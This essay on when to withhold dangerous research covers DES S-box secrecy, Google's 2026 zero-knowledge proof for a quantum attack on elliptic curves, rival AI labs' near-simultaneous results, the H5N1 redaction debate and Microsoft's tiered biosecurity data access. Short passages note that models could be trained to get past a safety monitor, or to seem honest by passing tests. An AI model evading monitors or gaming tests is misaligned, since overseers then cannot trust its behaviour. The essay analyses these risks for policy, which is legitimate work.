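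It is unclear how much these weak ciphers harmed their users. While the method was secret, IBM and the NSA were the only groups known to have been able to exploit them with it. The danger to users rose sharply when outsiders published the method, because by then there were many more weak ciphers than in 1974. A long silence can therefore make the eventual disclosure more harmful unless someone quietly warns designers first, and nobody seems to have warned the designers of FEAL.

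The weak ciphers may also have helped end the method's secrecy. Den Boer and Murphy both worked on FEAL, and Biham and Shamir say FEAL motivated the first version of their attack. DES was a much harder place to start because its designers had built it to resist this method. If IBM had taught others to build stronger ciphers without explaining why, outsiders might have taken longer to discover the method.

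### Weaknesses that IBM missed

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, which looks for sums of message bits and encrypted bits that reveal something about sums of key bits. According to Landau, it needs 2^43 encrypted messages to break DES, fewer than differential cryptanalysis needs. The attacker also doesn't have to choose the messages, only know their contents. Collecting that many messages is still a huge task, and Coppersmith did not think the attack was a practical threat.

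IBM required that no single output bit of an S-box be too close to a linear function of the inputs, which gave partial protection against linear cryptanalysis. A stronger rule would also have covered combinations of output bits, but Coppersmith does not remember the team using one. Landau thinks linear cryptanalysis was new when Matsui published it. Biham and Biryukov's *An Improvement of Davies' Attack on DES* later presented a third attack faster than trying every key, and proposed rules for S-boxes that would block it.

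Openness might have prevented these weaknesses. If IBM had published its rules while the Bureau was still taking comments, someone might have noticed that the linearity rule covered only single bits. This is speculation, and very few people were in a position to notice. But secrecy made such a correction less likely, since outsiders had to work out the rules before they could improve them.

### Suspicion of a hidden weakness

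Critics of the proposed standard thought its 56-bit key was too short, and some suspected that the NSA had weakened the S-boxes or hidden a trap door in them, which would let it read encrypted messages.

At a workshop in September 1977, participants objected that they could not fully assess DES because IBM would not share all its design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA had learned something sensitive while testing the cipher and had asked the company not to discuss it publicly, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978). Judging by what Coppersmith later wrote, there was a sensitive method to protect, but a company hiding a trap door could have given the same answer.

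The Senate committee's staff concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design but had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. Tuchman later attributed the key length to the limits of the chip instead. The committee published only a summary of a classified study, so the public could not check the findings. IBM had also hired two outside consultants, and Konheim reports that neither found evidence of a back door.

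Outsiders could not judge the S-boxes until they had rediscovered differential cryptanalysis. Biham and Shamir then showed that almost any structural change to DES made it much weaker, and that a version with random S-boxes was very easy to break. Someone who distrusted IBM's S-boxes and replaced them with random ones would have made DES far weaker.

The critics were right about the key, whose length was public. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a $250,000 computer to decrypt a DES message in 56 hours by trying keys. Landau attributes the breaking of DES to faster, cheaper chips rather than to differential or linear cryptanalysis. Independent experts had given useful warnings about the part of the design they could evaluate, but they had to guess about the rest.

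Distrust of unexplained designs continued after DES. In 1986 the NSA announced that from 1988 it would stop certifying DES products for government use and supply its own secret designs instead. Some in industry worried that this might let the agency eavesdrop on companies, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987). When NIST set out to replace DES in 1997, it ran an open competition, partly so that nobody would have reason to suspect a trap door.

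IBM and the Bureau also did some good by publishing a strong cipher with unexplained parts, because it gave outsiders a reason to learn cryptanalysis and something to practise on. Schneier credits the publication of DES with creating academic cryptography, whose first researchers began by trying to break the cipher or to understand the NSA's changes.

### The NSA's voluntary review of academic papers

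As academic cryptography grew, the NSA worried that researchers would publish ciphers it could not break, or alert foreign governments to weaknesses in their own. Its early dealings with researchers went badly. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to an engineering society to warn that papers at a coming symposium might break export law. The Senate committee found that he had acted on his own. The next year the Patent Office placed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. Davida could have gone to prison for two years if he disclosed how it worked. The Patent Office withdrew the order within months, after protests.

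In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a group of nine to find a compromise, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group first considered making researchers submit their papers to the agency. It rejected this, partly because its members had no security clearance and could not tell how much secrecy was needed. They proposed a voluntary trial instead:

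- The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal.
- It would return them promptly with any proposed changes, deletions or delays, and explain these as far as it could.
- An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
- Authors and journals could ignore the result.

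Davida was the group's only dissenter. He argued that it was hard to separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one. An advisory committee of the National Science Foundation, which funded much of the research, also objected, calling the plan a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's purpose, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*.

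By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the process. Although the scheme had caused alarm, the NSA raised security concerns about only two papers, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how these were resolved. The NSA still feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review article, judged that the scheme had failed and called for legislation.

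The rediscovery of differential cryptanalysis shows why the NSA had reason to worry. Biham and Shamir worked in Israel, and the cipher that prompted their work was Japanese, so an American review scheme would have covered them only if they had chosen to take part. Even within the United States, the NSA, like any such reviewer, might have to explain the danger to persuade an author to withhold a paper, and the explanation could itself reveal the secret.

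Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would suit other fields. Cryptography was tiny, few of its papers caused problems, and the NSA was expert enough to judge them because it made and broke ciphers itself. Alignment research has many more authors and no equivalent reviewer. The leading AI companies are best able to recognise a result that advances capability, but few researchers would want to send unpublished work to a company that could profit from it.

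### Hidden safeguards in AI

IBM's method stayed unknown for sixteen years because so few people were looking for such attacks, and cryptographers today cannot count on that much time. Few companies can study the largest AI models, but those that can are well-funded rivals working on similar systems. For results that need only a small model, a lead of even a few years seems unlikely.

Suppose an AI company finds a training method that makes models much less likely to deceive people, but publishing it would also show others how to make models more capable. Like IBM, the company could use the method in its own products and keep it secret. Its customers would be safer, as the banks were. Other companies would go on training models without the method, and some might release models prone to deception, much as FEAL's designers, who didn't know about differential cryptanalysis, released a cipher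 that was vulnerable to it.

IBM reduced this problem by putting its knowledge into a public standard. Anyone in the United States could use DES free of royalties, and a bank only had to follow the published steps to get the benefit of the S-boxes. Alignment has no comparable standard that lets a developer copy a safeguard exactly and get the same protection without understanding it. There are at least three things that might partly fill the gap:

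- A finished model that others can download, with the safeguard already trained in. This would spread the model's capability along with its protection, and further training could undo the safeguard. DES had a similar weakness, since people who altered it usually made it worse.
- A separate monitor that developers attach to their own models. This is closer to an S-box, because its maker could release it without explaining the design. But a monitor that works on one model may miss the same behaviour in another, and a developer could train a model to get past it.
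- A certificate from a body that tests models. Customers would not need to understand the tests. A developer whose model failed would still not know how to fix it, so certification would protect people only if it kept unsafe models off the market or if someone shared the method with developers privately.

Outsiders would also find it harder to check a hidden safeguard in AI than in DES. A cipher is a fixed procedure, and cryptographers can measure its resistance to a known attack by the number of messages the attack needs, such as 2^47. They could study DES for years even though IBM had not explained its design. AI companies change their models often and may not let outsiders inspect them, and there is no agreed measure of how far a model is from deceiving its users. A company could invite a few experts to examine its method in confidence, but IBM's consultants and the Senate's investigators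 did not end the suspicion about DES. Doubts about an unexplained AI safeguard could last even longer, because rediscovering the method would not necessarily show that a particular company had used it or that it had worked.

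## Proving a result while hiding the method: quantum attacks on encryption, 2026

IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret for sixteen years and gave no hint that it had a secret. In March 2026, Google announced a way to break a common kind of encryption with fewer quantum computing resources but withheld the method. A researcher in France published an equivalent method two months later. Google had disclosed what its method could do, so rivals knew what to look for.

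### The attack and its cost

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, private messages and most cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin. Each user has a private key, which is a large secret number, and a public key that a computer can easily calculate from it. Calculating the private key from the public key would take an ordinary computer far too long. Anyone who did so could forge the owner's signature and take their bitcoins, and nobody could reverse the payment.

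In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer quickly derive private keys from public keys in widely used encryption systems. Nobody has built a large enough one, and defenders want to know how large it must be. Researchers estimate this in logical qubits, units of quantum memory that each combine hundreds of error-prone physical qubits. They also count Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time.

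*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reported two designs from Google's team for a quantum attack that finds private keys. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. The best earlier designs needed either more than 100 billion gates, or about 200 million gates and far more qubits. The team estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could find a private key in about nine minutes if it did half the calculation in advance. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect one before it went through. Google's most advanced processor had 105 physical qubits, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*.

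### Why Google withheld the circuits

Craig Gidney, a member of the team, had found the main improvement about a year earlier and meant to publish it in full, as he had done with similar work. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Gidney recalls that others questioned whether this was wise. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a code-breaking quantum computer within a few years, but put the chance above 10%. If someone did, many companies would still be using vulnerable encryption, and publishing the circuit (the full sequence of quantum operations) might help attackers more than defenders.

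Defenders needed to know how large a quantum computer the attack would require. If they greatly overestimated this, they might delay switching to post-quantum cryptography, which resists quantum attacks but takes years to install. They also needed a reason to believe the new figures, since an unfounded alarm could itself damage confidence in a cryptocurrency. So, after consulting the US government, Google published the figures with a proof and withheld the circuits. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, urged other research teams to do the same.

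This plan separated what defenders needed from what only an attacker or another researcher could use, which is rarely possible with an alignment method. Its weakness was that hiding the circuits would protect people only if the circuits stayed secret until someone built a quantum computer large enough to run them. Google's own deadline for replacing its vulnerable encryption was 2029, almost three years away at the earliest.

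Another objection to this kind of secrecy, raised earlier by a commenter on one of Scott Aaronson's blog posts, was that an organisation able to build such a computer could surely work out how to run Shor's algorithm on it. A better circuit would still let it attack sooner, with a smaller machine, but by then it would probably employ people who could find the improvement themselves.

### What the proof showed and what it hid

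A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour. Your friend holds the balls behind their back, swaps them or not, and shows them to you again. You then say whether your friend swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would have a one-in-two chance of guessing right each time, and about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, your friend can be confident that the colours differ, but still doesn't know what colour either ball is.

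Google wanted to prove that it had a circuit of a certain size that could add two points on the elliptic curve used by Bitcoin. Shor's algorithm repeats this step many times, and it accounts for most of the cost. The proof worked like this:

1. Google published a program that counts a circuit's qubits and gates and tests it on 9,024 random inputs.
2. The program generated the test inputs from the secret circuit itself, so that Google could not simply choose easy ones.
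3. Google ran the program on the secret circuit, using software that also produces a short proof that the program ran correctly and the circuit passed.
4. Anyone could then check the proof without seeing the circuit.

A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing all 9,024 tests (0.999⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.00012). Shor's algorithm can tolerate occasional failures, so this is strict enough. But the proof covered only the addition step, and the nine-minute estimate also relied on assumptions about future hardware, which no such proof can establish.

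Cryptographers disagreed about how much the proof was worth. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, Simon (2026) asked a cryptography forum whether anyone had independently reviewed the attack, and said he usually doubted claims with missing details. One participant replied that the proof was arguably stronger than peer review for this kind of claim. Another saw no reason for secrecy, because a well-funded attacker could always hire people to reproduce the result.

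Two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a false proof that it had a circuit using fewer qubits than either of Google's and no Toffoli gates. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the company's researcher exploited bugs that made Google's program miscount, and that the checking software accepted the result as genuine. Google has since fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims. But the false proof showed that anyone relying on Google's proof was trusting a complicated piece of software instead of the judgment of experts. If Google had published the circuits, other researchers could have counted the gates themselves.

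Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published the program with thorough instructions. The company argued that people can learn from such a proof that they need to fix something, but that it does not replace eventual disclosure, because some defenders need the technical details.

### How the secret came out

On 1 June 2026, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, with a full design and its code. His circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He followed the field's usual practice of making results reproducible and left the debate about secrecy aside.

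Gidney congratulated him and confirmed that the key ideas were the same. Schrottenloher had worked them out from Google's own earlier papers. Four months before the announcement, Google had explained an important technique in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. To keep the circuits secret for longer, it would have had to withhold that paper too, although it had nothing to do with breaking encryption. Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year even without this clue, for three reasons:

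- Attention. Announcing a solution and refusing to share it makes people curious. Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney thought that wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred.
- Knowing that a solution exists. People who know that a problem has a solution don't waste time wondering whether it is impossible. Gidney's example is the statistician George Dantzig, who solved two open problems because he thought they were homework.
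- Pressure on the holder. The proof tells criminals and hostile governments whom to threaten for the method. Gidney thought it would be foolish to publish one if code-breaking quantum computers already existed.

He concluded that researchers should "just publish openly". The outcome supports him. Publishing the proof without the method delayed the method's release by two months, and nobody had a machine that could run the attack during that time.

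His first two reasons are weaker arguments against total silence. Gidney had his improvement for perhaps ten months before Google announced it, and nobody published an equivalent in that time. This fits his view that announcements attract competition, although Google's earlier paper was also unavailable for most of those months. But total silence would have left defenders relying on outdated estimates, and Google could not warn them without alerting its rivals.

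### Aaronson's comparison with 1940

Before Google's announcement, Aaronson had warned in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* that researchers would at some point stop publishing detailed estimates of what it takes to break real encryption. He compared them to Frisch and Peierls, who in 1940 estimated how much uranium a bomb would need and told only the British government.

In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson reports that he thought of Frisch and Peierls again when he heard about Google's plan. The cryptographers and security experts he most respected rejected the comparison. They told him that their field had decades of experience with such decisions and that the answer was to publish. If that frightened people still using vulnerable systems, they said, a fright might be what those people needed.

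The cryptographers have the better argument because an accurate warning is much more useful in cryptography. Users can replace their encryption, but people in a city can do little to protect themselves from an atomic bomb. Frisch and Peierls also kept their estimate secret, whereas Google published its estimate and withheld only the method. The comparison would fit better if a quantum computer were about to arrive and users had no time to switch.

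Aaronson doubted that Google's secrecy would last long, because other groups now knew that a smaller circuit existed. One of his readers recalled a case from 2017, when researchers announced an attack on a conventional encryption system without giving the details, and someone else worked out the method within a week.

### How quickly rivals match AI results

AI companies have recently made some of the same discoveries within days or weeks of each other. A well-known example involves 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that every method of solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables and c is some positive constant. In late October 2026 OpenAI published its AI's proof that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic then published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time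 Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said its model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. If OpenAI had kept its result secret, it would have gained little or no lead time over Anthropic.

Two mathematicians also posted simpler proofs within days, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists. Their speed shows how fast experts can build on a published result, but not how fast they would have found the result without it. In November both companies solved an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem by proving that VP differs from VNP, as the blog's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) notes.

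These double discoveries may not be typical, because people notice coincidences more than results only one company has. In early October OpenAI published solutions to 372 major open problems, but its AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it tried, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). It is unclear how many of the 372 a rival had also solved. Nobody appears to have systematically measured how long AI companies take to match each other's unpublished work.

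The gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how long a company's lead lasts. Leading companies keep many of their training methods secret, but others soon build models that perform about as well. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. On a different index, the gap shrank from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026, according to yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

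These figures probably understate how long a secret method stays useful. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. Companies also use new methods for some time before they release a model. And an open-weight developer may reach the same score without finding the method that the leading company is hiding.

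If a leading company's AI can rediscover a result by itself, an open-weight model may be able to do so a few months later. Anyone with enough computing power could then look for it, including people who would never agree to keep it secret.

### Whether AI agents shorten the lead time further

On 30 May 2026 a public contest called ECDSA.Fail invited people to improve the kind of circuit that Google had hidden. More than a hundred participants used AI agents that could change a circuit, test it and try again with little supervision. The organisers scored each circuit by multiplying its qubits by its average number of Toffoli gates, so a lower score was better. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 July the best score was less than half of Google's. The contest's task was easier than Google's, but a contest circuit adapted to the full attack still scored about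 a third lower than Google's circuit.

The agents were much better at improving the key idea than at finding it. An earlier paper had described the underlying approach, but no participant applied it to this problem until Schrottenloher published his design. Agents then quickly implemented and refined that design. Because the contest had begun only days before the design was published, Long and colleagues do not conclude that agents could never have made the connection. The contest suggests that AI can quickly work out the rest of a secret once part of it is public, but it is weaker evidence about a secret that nobody has hinted at.

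A dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, provides some evidence that hints matter. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on the equations for almost a year, with help from AI, before a breakthrough on 15 August 2026. Rumours spread, and the two heard that OpenAI believed Anthropic had solved a major open problem, according to an account on Willison's blog. OpenAI started its own effort on 1 September. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations can break down, at a cost of millions of dollars, The Next Web reports. Buckmaster and Alpöge had published results on closely related problems rather than the same one, and it is unclear how much the rumour influenced OpenAI. But if a rumour can lead a rival to put that much effort into a problem, even a vague announcement may lose a company most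 of its lead.

AI can also work backwards from a published clue. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an October 2026 report of a downloadable model turning published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

### Alignment insights and well-defined problems

A rival who wants to solve 3-SAT faster knows exactly what counts as success, and a computer can check the proof. The same was true of Google's circuits. Alignment researchers often have neither advantage. Suppose a company discovers a way to train models that deceive people less. A rival might not know that such a method exists, and even after finding it, might not know whether its model had become more honest or just better at passing the tests. Long and colleagues say that their method of using agents works poorly when checking is unreliable or expensive. The alignment part of a discovery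 could therefore take much longer to rediscover than a mathematical proof.

The capability benefit may be easier to find. If the same discovery also makes training cheaper or improves a model's score on reasoning tests, developers can already detect that, and they are trying thousands of changes in search of such gains. They could find it without learning anything about deception.

This affects when to publish. In the invented example used earlier, there was a single lead time of ten months, and each month of silence avoided 3 units of harm but lost 2 units of alignment progress. Rivals might instead find the capability benefit after three months but still need ten to find the alignment benefit. Staying silent for all ten months would then avoid 3 × 3 = 9 units of harm but lose 10 × 2 = 20 units of progress, a net loss of 11. Publishing after three months would give a net gain of 9 − 6 =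 3. A researcher who withholds such a result should therefore watch for signs that others have found the capability benefit, and publish soon after they do. Those signs may be hard to spot, because a rival that finds the benefit has good reason to stay silent too.

Zero-knowledge proofs are unlikely to help much. A company could use one to prove that its model had passed a safety test without revealing how it had trained the model, but the proof would be only as convincing as the test. Rivals would also learn from the proof that a better method existed. They could get much the same hint from a product that used the method, by comparing the new model with their own. They could also try to hire the people who built it, which would be a much milder form of the pressure that Gidney described.

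## Publishing findings without methods: the H5N1 influenza papers

The fourth condition for withholding a result is that it still reaches those who need it for protective or scientific work. Google's quantum team could meet this condition fairly easily, because most defenders only needed to know how large a computer the attack would take. The condition was harder to meet in 2011, when a US advisory board asked two teams of virologists to publish their bird flu findings without the methods. Health laboratories in many countries might have used the missing details, but nobody had a way to send them only to those laboratories.

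### What the two teams found

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that scientists first identified in people in 1997. It rarely infects humans and hardly ever passes between them, but by 2011 about 59% of the people known to have caught it had died. It had not caused a pandemic in almost fifteen years, and some experts thought it never would.

Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each produced modified H5N1 viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists consider the best animal model for human flu. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

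The finding showed that such a virus might arise naturally, so governments could start to prepare. But members of the advisory board feared that the full papers would help someone make one on purpose, perhaps one that could kill more people than the 1918 pandemic. Another worry was that the virus could escape from a laboratory.

Nobody knew how dangerous the modified viruses would be to people. Early reports described them as both lethal to ferrets and easy to catch. The editor of *Science* later said that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012). CIDRAP is an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota that runs a news service.

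### The request to redact

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts that advises the US government, reviewed both manuscripts in the autumn of 2011. Its members unanimously recommended that the papers leave out most of the experimental detail. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) explains that the papers were to give the general conclusions but omit whatever would let someone repeat the experiments. Fouchier's team received this advice, which was not binding, on 1 December, and the government announced it on 20 December.

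The board had never asked for this before. In 2005 it considered a paper on re-creating the 1918 flu virus and decided not to oppose publication of the details.

Paul Keim, who chaired the board, did not expect the details to stay secret. He wanted to give vaccine and drug developers a head start, and described the advice as a request to postpone publication rather than censorship. His argument therefore also depended on the fifth condition, that someone uses the time gained.

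According to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, and Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, both answered that flu researchers needed the details. Alberts said his decision would depend heavily on whether the government produced a written plan for giving the omitted information to all responsible scientists who asked for it. The government said it was working on a system for secure access. Fouchier's team agreed to revise its paper but disagreed with the advice.

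The government spoke of sharing the details with people who had a legitimate need, which suggests a short list, while Alberts, at *Science*, wanted to include every responsible scientist who asked. A longer list makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the details, going from 20 recipients to 200 raises the chance of at least one leak from 18% to 87%.

A short list would also have caused trouble abroad. Countries where H5N1 circulates send virus samples to laboratories elsewhere through a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO). Under an agreement of May 2011, countries that receive samples should share the benefits of studying them. On 30 December WHO warned that the new research must not undermine this agreement, in a statement included in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1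 Avian Influenza* (2013). A country that had supplied samples and then had to ask the US government for the results might well have stopped sending samples.

### Why nobody built the sharing system

In mid-February 2012 WHO brought 22 experts to Geneva. They concluded that sharing the details only with those who needed them was impractical, and that the papers' likely benefits to public health outweighed the risk of publishing them in full. As Butler reported in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, the experts wanted publication delayed a few months so that WHO could explain the work to the public and ease safety concerns. Most of the 22 were flu researchers, who had an interest in open publication. Keim, who attended, was reportedly disappointed.

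The US government still had no system at the end of March. The advisory board blamed complex questions, many of them legal. Someone would have had to decide which foreign scientists qualified, what they could tell their colleagues, and what would happen if they broke the rules. Officials did not start working on these questions until two journals were already waiting to publish.

The details had also spread by then. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, and many flu researchers had seen the manuscripts. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, thought the research should never have received funding, but he saw little point in restricting the papers. "Information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified," he told Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. He expected anything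 still secret to leak online.

Redaction might not have stopped a skilled laboratory. The board noted that both teams had used well-known techniques, and a redacted paper would still have revealed that the result was possible. Redaction offered more protection against people who could follow instructions but not design the experiments themselves.

### What changed the board's mind

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons.

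The majority now thought the papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term, because none of the viruses described seemed to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. It added that Fouchier should not include anything that would help someone make a virus with both properties. Because of new field data, it also believed the details could improve surveillance for dangerous changes in viruses from birds, people and other mammals. The same information might help officials decide which vaccines to stockpile. The majority also feared that other countries would think the United States was keeping useful health information from them, and would cooperate less.

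The six dissenters drew the opposite conclusion about Fouchier's viruses, which seemed to them as dangerous as the natural strain. They also doubted that the details would soon help anyone. A virus might adapt differently in the wild than in a laboratory, so people looking for the laboratory changes could miss more important ones. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly contagious virus before it spread.

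These objections bear on the fourth condition. If health laboratories could not yet use the details, withholding them for a year or two would have done little harm. The majority's reply relied partly on then-unpublished field data, so outsiders could not check it at the time. Kawaoka thought his explanation had helped, because he had shown the board how close circulating viruses already were to being able to spread this way. That would make surveillance more urgent, but it does not resolve the objection about the speed of surveillance.

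Without a system for sharing the details selectively, the board could only choose between giving them to everyone and giving them to no one new. Both sides said such a system was badly needed. The majority expected other findings very soon that would be too dangerous to publish but that some researchers and health officials would need to see.

On 19 April the US government accepted the board's advice, as Collins (2012) announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*. Fouchier still had to deal with the Dutch government, which had said in March that it was investigating whether it could block his paper with export controls, normally used for sensitive goods and technology. He objected that a scientific paper should not need an export licence, but he applied for one and received it. If the government had refused the licence, a voluntary restriction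 on publication would have become a legal one.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. According to the blog emptywheel, *Science* devoted a whole issue to H5N1 and made it free to read, so a paper the board had wanted to restrict reached more readers than most. It was far too soon for the blog to call the board's fears entirely unfounded, and even years without an attack would be weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

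### From controlling papers to controlling experiments

Redaction could not prevent a laboratory accident, since a virus can escape whether or not anyone has published a paper on it. In December 2011 Michael Osterholm, a board member who also directed CIDRAP, suggested reviewing dangerous experiments when scientists propose them. If reviewers stop an experiment at that stage, it never produces a virus that could escape or results that could leak.

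On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced that they would voluntarily suspend experiments on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, along with work on the viruses they already had. They planned to stop for 60 days but did not resume until January 2013. Unlike the board's advice on the papers, the suspension did not require a system for sharing withheld details.

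The US government published its first policy on dual-use research in the life sciences on 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting. It required federal agencies to assess proposals involving certain dangerous pathogens before funding them. Agencies could require changes to an experiment or decide how its results should circulate. If the risk remained serious, they could ask for redaction, classify the work or withdraw funding. Ebright welcomed the early review but told Butler and Ledford that nobody independent would check the agencies' decisions. NIH reviewed its own projects and found fewer than ten that needed further management.

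In October 2014 the government went further and paused funding for experiments that could make flu and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and added another review before funding, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). The new review panel later approved two H5N1 projects, in the Wisconsin and Rotterdam laboratories that had started the dispute. Officials disclosed the projects only after criticism, and still did not release the panel's risk assessment, according to UW–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*. The public had to trust that the review was sound, much as it had to trust the Senate's summary on DES.

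A 2024 policy combined the earlier rules and divided risky research into two categories, dual-use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. COGR, an association of research institutions, complained that the policy vastly expanded the list of agents and experiments needing review and heavily burdened researchers. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new and more harmful properties. NIH ended support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine.

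The replacement came on 20 July 2026. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition on this kind of research. It works as follows:

1. Before applying for federal money, researchers must state in writing whether their experiment would, or might, make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways.
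2. Agencies may not fund an experiment that would do so and could seriously harm society.
3. If an experiment only might do so, a single independent body reviews it, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency.
4. If funded work unexpectedly crosses the line, the researchers must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours.

Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The review body can also audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work is safe. For the third step, an outcome counts as possible if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are conceivable but very unlikely.

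The US Government says that it would need new legislation to stop privately funded experiments, which the policy alone cannot do. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, remains legal and eligible for funding unless it involves a country or institution of concern. The ban does apply once someone proposes to make the agent.

Many scientists think the policy will also stop useful work. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, says it could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it will discourage all research on infectious disease. Both comments appear in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report republished by 虎嗅网. It also says that 40 projects halted in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. A microbiologists'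 society told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer laboratories and training instead of prohibiting research (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed rules, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until both the rules and the new review system are in place.

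### A restricted-sharing system in use

Thirteen years later, a team led by Microsoft produced a working version of what the board had asked for. Companies that make DNA to order screen each request for sequences that could produce something dangerous. The team found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that got past this screening. It tested software from four developers, which missed hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences. After the developers updated their software, each version missed only a few percent, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). The team ran these tests on a computer and did not have to make the proteins.

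The team published in *Science* on 2 October 2025, once the updates were in wide use. It had consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations on how much to reveal. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could reproduce and build on the work, while others wanted restraint. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the resulting system, which divides the data and code into tiers by how hazardous they are. The paper is open to everyone. To see the more sensitive material, a researcher applies to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, and states who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts decides, and successful applicants sign an agreement that can forbid them to share the material.

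Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. The rules allow IBBIS to release material once it is no longer dangerous, and specify how to hand over the archive if IBBIS closes. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally accepted such an arrangement.

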